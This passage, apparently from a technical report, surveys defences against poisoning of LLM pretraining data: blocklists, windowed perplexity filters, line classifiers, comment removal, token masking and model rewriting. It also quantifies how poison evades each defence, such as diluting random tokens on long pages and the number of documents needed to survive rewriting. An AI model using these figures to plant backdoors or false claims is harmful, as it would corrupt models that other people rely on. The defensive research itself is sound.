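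Screening whole sources may harm small languages the most. A filter whose scoring model is poor in a language flags more of that language's honest pages, and pooling makes this bias worse. If the test flags 30% of a language's honest pages instead of 5%, the rule of six in 20 rejects 58% of its honest domains. Even at a 20% false-alarm rate, the rule rejects about one honest domain in five. A defender should therefore set the threshold separately for each language, using sites that speakers of the language have checked.

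A wrong blocklist entry can also do more damage in a small language. If one newspaper publishes a third of the language's web pages, blocking it by mistake removes a third of the corpus. But small languages may also need more protection from poison than English does. Graf and colleagues warn that an attacker could fill a larger share of the text in a language with few pages, and multilingual datasets often depend heavily on the smaller Wikipedias. It would make sense for speakers of such a language to review the few domains that supply most of its text.

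The owner of a wrongly listed domain is unlikely to find out, because the site still works and the owner has probably never heard of the dataset that omits its text. Developers also copy lists from one another, as Olmo 3's did from FineWeb and RefinedWeb, so one mistake can spread to several corpora. An honest person who buys a domain that once hosted spam may inherit its place on the list. Developers could reduce these problems by publishing the reason and date for each entry, setting an expiry date and letting owners object.

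### Gambling and pornography in Chinese training data

Chinese web text shows what can happen when bad sources get through. In *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined the vocabulary of OpenAI's GPT-4o, the fixed set of tokens from which the model builds all its text. Developers build this kind of vocabulary by repeatedly merging the most frequent neighbouring pieces of text, so a long phrase becomes a single token only if it is very common in the data. Among the tokens with more than two Chinese characters, they classed 773 (46.6%) as polluted, compared with none in the vocabulary of the earlier GPT-4. Most of the polluted tokens came from online gambling (27.7% of the long tokens) or pornography (13.2%).

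The publishers of this material wanted customers and probably weren't trying to damage language models, so it isn't poison in the strict sense. But it seems to have affected GPT-4o, which correctly explained 88.0% of normal long tokens and only 43.7% of polluted ones. When asked to repeat a token exactly, it succeeded with 96.0% of normal tokens and 54.2% of polluted ones.

OpenAI hasn't published its training data, so outsiders can't tell how much of it was polluted. In mC4, a public multilingual version of C4, the researchers estimated that 2.14% of the Chinese text was polluted.

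Many of the phrases look innocent. One token means "green grass" but is also the name of a pornographic app, and neither a randomness filter nor a list of obscene words would catch it. To classify such phrases, the researchers searched for them on Google and looked at what kinds of websites used them, so they judged each phrase by its sources, as in a pooled test. Gambling and pornography sites tend to be bad throughout, and blocklists often have categories for both. Source screening would probably have removed much of this text, provided the lists covered Chinese domains well.

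Source-level screening would have worked less well for one news page that the researchers found in mC4. Most of the text was normal, but the page began and ended with gambling and other spam, and the name of one lottery game appeared 67 times. Blocklisting the site would have removed the news along with the spam, and allowing it would have kept all 67 mentions.

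## Screening passages, and rewriting pages

A passage-level filter could have cut the gambling spam from that page and kept the news. It can also find poison that a page-level filter misses, because a short random passage hardly changes the average score of a long page. But it raises more false alarms, leaves gaps in the remaining text and sometimes leaves part of the poison behind.

### Dilution

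The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose that a page contains 650 random tokens, and that a scoring model has a loss of 11 nats on each of them and 3 nats on each token of ordinary text. (A nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural.) Ordinary text then has a perplexity of e³, about 20, and the random passage has one of e¹¹, about 60,000. If the page also contains n ordinary tokens, the perplexity of the whole is

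PPL = exp( (650 × 11 + 3n) / (650 + n) )

| Ordinary tokens on the page | Share of the page that is random | Perplexity of the page |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 81% | 13,000 |
| 670 | 49% | 1,000 |
| 2,600 | 20% | 100 |
| 10,000 | 6% | 33 |

All four pages contain the same random passage, but a filter with a cutoff of 100 easily rejects the two shortest and misses the longest. A page passes the filter if less than about a fifth of it is random, because (ln 100 − 3)/(11 − 3) ≈ 0.2.

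Most web pages are too short to hide 650 random tokens from a filter that scores whole pages. The FineWeb sample filtered in *FinerWeb-10BT* (Henriksson, Tarkka and Ginter, 2025) has 10 billion tokens in 15 million documents, or about 670 tokens per document. On a page of that length, the whole-page filter would detect a passage of 650 random tokens but miss one of up to about 165.

### Scoring a page in windows

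One remedy is to divide the page into windows of, say, 256 tokens and score each separately. A random passage of 650 tokens fills at least one whole window wherever it starts. That window has a perplexity of about 60,000 no matter how long the page is.

Scoring text in windows adds little computation if the defender is already running a perplexity filter. Most of the computation goes into running the model, which already calculates a loss for every token, so the filter only has to average those losses over shorter stretches of text.

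False alarms are a bigger problem. The page with 10,000 ordinary tokens has 41 full windows. If the filter flags 0.1% of honest windows, and errors in different windows are independent, the chance that it flags at least one window on an honest page of this length is

1 − 0.999⁴¹ ≈ 4%

A defender who drops every page with a flagged window would therefore lose 4% of long honest pages. Deleting only the flagged windows would lose 0.1% of the text, though nearly all the deleted windows would still be honest, because poison is so rare. In practice, errors probably cluster, since a page of race results, for example, might trigger the filter in most of its windows. Fewer than 4% of pages would then lose text, but some of those would lose most of it.

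Because random windows score so high, the defender can reduce false alarms by raising the cutoff from 100 to, say, 1,000. The higher cutoff would not flag the printed hash from the earlier example, which has a perplexity of about 256 even when it fills a window by itself.

A higher cutoff is more likely to leave part of the poison behind. At a cutoff of 1,000, the filter flags a window only if about half of its tokens are random. A passage of 650 random tokens might fill two windows and extend 69 tokens into the window on either side. The filter would delete the two full windows and keep the other two. In the backdoor documents that Souly and colleagues used, the trigger comes just before the random tokens, so the trigger would remain, followed by 69 tokens of gibberish, and that might still be enough to teach the backdoor. A defender should therefore treat a flagged window as the middle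 of a suspicious passage and extend the cut in both directions until the loss returns to normal.

The trigger is too small for this method to find. A single odd token with a loss of 15 nats raises the perplexity of an ordinary 256-token window from about 20 to 21. Missing the trigger doesn't matter if the filter deletes the gibberish, because the trigger then has nothing to set off. But if the planted behaviour is a fluent harmful answer, the filter will probably miss both the trigger and the answer.

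Deleting a passage also joins two pieces of text that were not next to each other. If a filter removes the results table from the cycling club's race report, the next paragraph might begin "That gap was the largest in the club's history" when the text before it no longer mentions a gap. A model trained on many such joins would learn some false connections between sentences. The developer can avoid this by splitting the page into two documents at the cut, though this makes the documents shorter.

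### Cutting lines

Lines are a more natural unit than fixed windows because their boundaries often match the structure of the page. C4's filters delete individual lines using simple rules. The pipeline in *FLUX* goes further, removing bad lines where it can instead of rejecting whole pages. *FLUX* compares several versions of the pipeline on the same crawl by training a 530-million-parameter model on the output of each.

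| Filtering | Tokens left after deduplication | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|---|
| Web address and language only | 42.4 billion | 41.76 |
| Rules that reject whole pages | 23.4 billion | 44.24 |
| Page rules plus line cutting | 21.0 billion | 44.68 |
| Final version, with more line cutting and fewer page rules | 27.2 billion | 45.45 |

The final version kept 16% more text than the page rules and had the highest score. Adding line cutting to the full set of page rules only reduced the text further, so the extra text came from replacing some of the page rules with line rules.

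The final version does drop a page if line cutting removes more than 5% of its tokens, on the grounds that the rest is probably poor too. This rule is also a sensible precaution against poison. In the dilution example, the 650 random tokens make up 6% of the longest page, so a pipeline that detected them would discard all four pages. It would cut out the passage and keep the rest only if the page had more than 13,000 tokens.

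Line-filtering rules detect only the faults their designers thought of. Henriksson and colleagues instead trained a classifier to recognise bad lines. They had the language model GPT-4o mini label each of 328,472 lines from 20,000 FineWeb documents as clean or briefly describe its problem. After they cleaned up the labels and grouped them into nine categories, 86% of the lines counted as clean. The rest included formatting errors, advertising, copyright notices and navigation menus. Two people checked a sample and agreed fairly well with the labels (κ of 0.78 and 0.67 for clean versus not clean).

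They then trained a much smaller model on these labels and ran it on the 10-billion-token sample, where it removed 8% or 25% of the data, depending on the cutoff. Small models trained on either filtered version needed about a third less training to reach the best score that models trained on the unfiltered data achieved on a test of common sense.

This classifier has several weaknesses as a defence against poison. It wrongly rejected 9% of the clean lines in a test set. Its labels mark program code and bibliographic references as low quality, so it would remove much of the technical text that page filters already handle badly. It also judges each line in isolation, although GPT-4o mini was given up to 15 consecutive lines at a time, so a line that makes no sense in its context could pass. The labelled lines come from FineWeb, which contains very little known poison. A defender could generate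 random lines and add them to the training examples, since their correct labels would already be known.

A line filter also depends on the extraction program to preserve line breaks. If the program returns a page as one line, the filter must keep or drop the whole page. Henriksson and colleagues split such long lines into segments of up to 200 characters, breaking at the end of a sentence where possible.

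Classifiers of this kind are slow compared with simpler ones. *FLUX* reports that a fastText classifier, which uses only words and short word sequences, processed 100 billion tokens in 30 minutes, while a BERT model with 110 million parameters, similar in type to the line classifier, took 1,290 minutes. At those rates, FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens would take the fastText classifier about three days and the BERT model more than four months.

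### Removing comments

A region filter uses a page's HTML structure to remove the parts where strangers can write. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* proposes an extraction program that recognises comment sections. The program could delete these sections before extracting the text, or keep them separate and apply stricter filters based on quality or age.

Scoring comments separately solves the problem of dilution. The planted comments in that study were perhaps 50 tokens long, about 7% of an average FineWeb page. Gibberish that short would barely affect the page's score but would stand out in a score for the comment alone. A fluent comment that praises one car maker over another would still look normal. Region filtering, which deletes the whole comment section, removes it anyway because it selects text by who could have written it, not by how it reads. This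 is its main advantage over the other passage methods.

Removing users' posts also removes honest discussion. On a news site, the article usually matters more than the comments, but on a forum or a question-and-answer site, the users' posts are the content. The classifier behind DCLM-baseline was even trained with popular Reddit answers as examples of good text. A defender would have to exempt such sites or filter their posts individually.

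Choosing an extraction program is already a way of filtering regions, since some programs discard much more of the page than others. *FLUX* compares two programs on the same 10,000 archive files. Resiliparse, which DCLM-baseline uses, extracted 54.6 billion English tokens. Trafilatura, which FineWeb uses, extracted 35.5 billion and took about seven times as long. A small model trained on Trafilatura's output scored 0.433 on average, compared with 0.409 for one trained on the same amount of text from Resiliparse. The estimate that 71.9% of planted comments survive extraction is based on Resiliparse, so it may not hold for a stricter program.

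### Filtering single tokens

The finest unit a filter can work on is the token. Instead of cutting tokens out of the text, the developer can leave them out of the training loss:

L = −(1/M) Σ mᵢ ln p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

where mᵢ is 0 for a flagged token and 1 for any other, and M is the number of tokens with mᵢ = 1. The model still reads a flagged token as context for later ones, but training doesn't teach it to produce that token. This is called loss masking. A stricter version, removal, also replaces each flagged token with a placeholder, so that the model never reads the original.

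The best evidence for the method comes from *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026), a study from Anthropic and Stanford. Rathi and Radford aimed to remove medical knowledge rather than poison, while keeping closely related knowledge such as biology. They filtered FineWeb-Edu by token or by document and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on the filtered data.

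To compare the methods, they calculated how much less computation a model trained on unfiltered text would need to reach the same loss on medical text. For the largest model, the factor was more than 7,000 with token removal and about 30 with document filtering. In models with 521 million parameters, token filtering also reduced knowledge of biology less for the same loss of medical knowledge. The largest filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams. Their scores in subjects outside biology and medicine did not noticeably change, though token filtering slightly lowered their biology scores.

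Much of the advantage comes from documents that mix subjects. Only about 23% of documents contained no medical tokens, so a document filter had to leave many scattered medical passages in place. It flagged 18% of documents as medical, but only half of the tokens in those documents were medical, so it also deleted harmless text.

Token filtering needs a classifier that uses a word's context, since "virus" may be a medical or a computer-security term. Rathi and Radford combined two small language models, one reading left to right and the other right to left, and trained a simple classifier on their internal representations. They report that their final version has 224 million parameters. By a common estimate, running a model on a token takes a third as much computation as training it on that token. A classifier of this size would therefore add less than a tenth to the computation needed to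 train a 1.8-billion-parameter model, and well under 1% for a 70-billion-parameter model.

The method should suit random-token poison in one respect, because masking the random tokens in a denial-of-service backdoor stops training from rewarding gibberish, even if the trigger stays in the text. The remaining sentences also keep their order and most of their context. A defender could easily create labels by inserting random tokens into clean pages and recording where they are.

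But a filter for poison has to be more thorough than a filter for a subject. A model trained on a tenth of the original medical text will probably know much less medicine. If a filter misses a tenth of the random tokens in each of 250 poisoned documents, the trigger still precedes some gibberish in every one. Rathi and Radford found that even a few wrong labels made their filter much less effective. They could compensate by flagging more tokens, but the model then lost some of its other knowledge. Delaying the filter until 40% through training made it about ten times less effective, so a defender who discovers poison late can't expect masking to undo what the model has already learned.

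*Explainable Token-level Noise Filtering for LLM Fine-tuning Datasets* (2026) applies a related idea to fine-tuning data. The method gives each token in an answer three scores, uses them to identify noisy tokens, and masks those tokens during training. It is meant to improve fine-tuning, so it doesn't show how well masking works against an attacker. Older results from ONION give reason for caution with single-word triggers, since nearly half of the words it deleted from poisoned reviews were not triggers.

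### Rewriting the page

Developers increasingly use language models to rewrite web pages in cleaner prose, mainly to get more and better training text. Rewriting also reduces noise, because the model produces likely sentences with roughly the same meaning as the original, and a random string has no meaning to preserve.

Graf and colleagues measured this in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. They took pages that had passed their quality filters and planted one of four kinds of poison in each. Then they split the text into paragraphs of up to 225 words, had GPT-4o mini paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia, and joined the paraphrases.

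| Planted text | Documents | What they checked for | Survival rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trigger and 256 random characters | 257 | Trigger and random characters | 1.2 |
| A trigger and a word-for-word repeat of the question | 310 | Repeated text after the trigger | 1.0 |
| A trigger and a harmful answer | 300 | Trigger | 6.7 |
| A trigger and a harmful answer | 300 | Harmful answer | 70.0 |
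| A claim that one product is better than another | 300 | Claim | 65.3 |

The random characters survived in about three of 257 documents. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between 0.2% and 3.4%. An attacker would need about 21,000 documents with random characters to get 250 through the rewriting step, but only about 380 with product claims.

The trigger rarely survived, but 70% of the harmful answers did. Without the trigger, the document can't teach a hidden backdoor, though the remaining answers might make a model slightly more willing to give harmful answers in general. Ordinary testing could reveal this effect because it doesn't depend on a trigger.

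Rewriting may even make a false claim more likely to survive filtering, because the paraphrase puts it in the neutral, polished style that quality classifiers tend to score highly. Some projects also make several versions of each page, so one false claim could enter the training set in several wordings, and deduplication would be less likely to remove them.

The experiment didn't include Markov text, which is a different problem. A rewriting model might turn the earlier example into "The committee voted to close the bridge, which her second husband had painted." This sentence is grammatical and would have a normal perplexity, but it is as baseless as the original. If this happened often, rewriting would hide the evidence that the text was nonsense, so a defender should screen pages for randomness before rewriting them.

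Paraphrasing fine-tuning data doesn't reliably stop every attack. Draganov and colleagues tested it, among other defences, against their own attack, which can survive this kind of cleaning.

### What rewriting costs and adds

Rewriting a corpus takes far more computation than most filters, though small models have reduced the amount needed. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model with 1.7 billion parameters produced 486 billion tokens in about 14,700 H100 GPU-hours. An earlier project with a 70-billion-parameter model needed about 352,000 GPU-hours for 400 billion tokens. Rewriting all of FineWeb at its original length would take about 450,000 GPU-hours at the faster rate and more than 13 million at the slower one. A defender could avoid most of this computation by rewriting only the pages that look doubtful.

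Training on pages rewritten by a model with about a billion parameters usually produced as good a model as using a larger rewriter, but the smaller rewriter may not remove poison as well as GPT-4o mini did. When the 1.7-billion-parameter model was asked to turn pages into math problems with solutions, only 68% of its outputs contained a complete solution. A model that often fails to follow its instructions might also copy strings it should have dropped.

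Plain paraphrasing has a modest effect on quality. Niklaus and colleagues trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens and averaged their scores on 12 benchmarks. Training on a mixture of educational FineWeb pages and Wikipedia-style paraphrases gave a score of 13.14, compared with 11.82 for the FineWeb pages alone and 13.77 for DCLM's web text. Rewriting pages as tutorials, tables or mathematical problems gave higher scores, from 14.30 to 15.31. These formats change the text much more than a paraphrase does, so the survival rates from the paraphrasing experiment may not apply to them.

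Models trained only on rewritten text did worse than those trained on a mixture. For tutorials, the score fell from 14.30 to 12.32 without the original pages. This limits the security benefit, because rewriting doesn't affect poison in the half of the data that the developer leaves unchanged. The developer would need to screen those pages more strictly or take them from better-known sources.

Rewritten text is also less varied than the original. In a sample of 10,000 math problems from one rewriting model, 7,619 began with the same label. Niklaus and colleagues found that models trained on more varied outputs tended to do better, even when the outputs followed the requested format less closely.

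A rewriting model can also introduce errors. *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* (2025) reports factual errors in 15.09% of model-written documents from a smaller experiment and 8.65% from a larger one, both higher than the rate in real documents. These figures probably overstate the risk of rewriting, because the model in that study wrote new documents related to existing ones, and a paraphrase leaves less room for invention.

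Tests on trained models are more encouraging. In *Recycling the Web* (2025), adding rewritten text to the best tenth of the raw text raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 23.4% to 26.6% on a test of common misconceptions and from 51.3% to 54.3% on general-knowledge questions. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rewriting, because the model trained with rewritten text also had a larger pool of text to learn from.

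Developers can train the rewriter to stay closer to its source. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) shows examples in which an ordinary model produced generic advice or a summary, while models rewarded for faithfulness kept more of the original content. Such training reduces invented facts, but a faithful rewriter presumably also preserves more of the planted false claims.

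### Combining the methods

The methods fail on different kinds of poison, which is the main reason to combine them.

| Method | Catches | Misses | Destroys | Costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source screening | Domains that serve only poison, even if it is fluent | New or small domains, and comments planted on honest sites | Every honest page on a rejected domain | Very little computation for a list, but regular research to maintain it |
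| Page screening | Pages that are random or Markov text throughout | Short random passages on long pages, and most fluent poison | The rest of the page, and sometimes whole genres such as software manuals | Little for rules, about 140,000 GPU-hours to score FineWeb with a small neural model |
| Passage screening | Random bursts on pages of any length, and planted comments if the filter deletes the comment section | Single-token triggers, and fluent passages outside the comments | Tables, code and odd lines, and sometimes the connection between the sentences around them | About the same as page scoring for windows, more for a line classifier |
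| Rewriting | Random strings and most triggers | Most false claims and harmful answers | The original wording, some variety and possibly some facts | About 450,000 GPU-hours for FineWeb with a small model |

A blocklist should come first, so that later steps have fewer pages to process. After extraction, one run of a scoring model can be used to screen both pages and passages, with a different cutoff for each. Markov text is slightly odd throughout, so the average score for the whole page detects it better than the score of a single window. The average also varies less, so its cutoff can be lower. The window score is better for detecting a burst of random tokens, and its cutoff can be much higher.

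What to do with a flagged passage depends partly on who could have written it. If it is in a comment section, deleting the comment is usually enough, because the article probably has a different author. If it is in the main text, the site's owner may have planted it. The ordinary text around it may be there only to get the page through the filters, so it is safer to drop the whole page and count the detection against the domain when pooling its pages. Where text is scarce, as in a small language, a reviewer could check the page before the developer discards it.

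Rewriting makes most sense as a last step for pages that have passed these checks but still contain a lot of noise, such as badly scanned books. It adds little protection against poison that reads well. Combining source screening with comment removal is more useful against such poison, because both can exclude a false statement without detecting that it is false.
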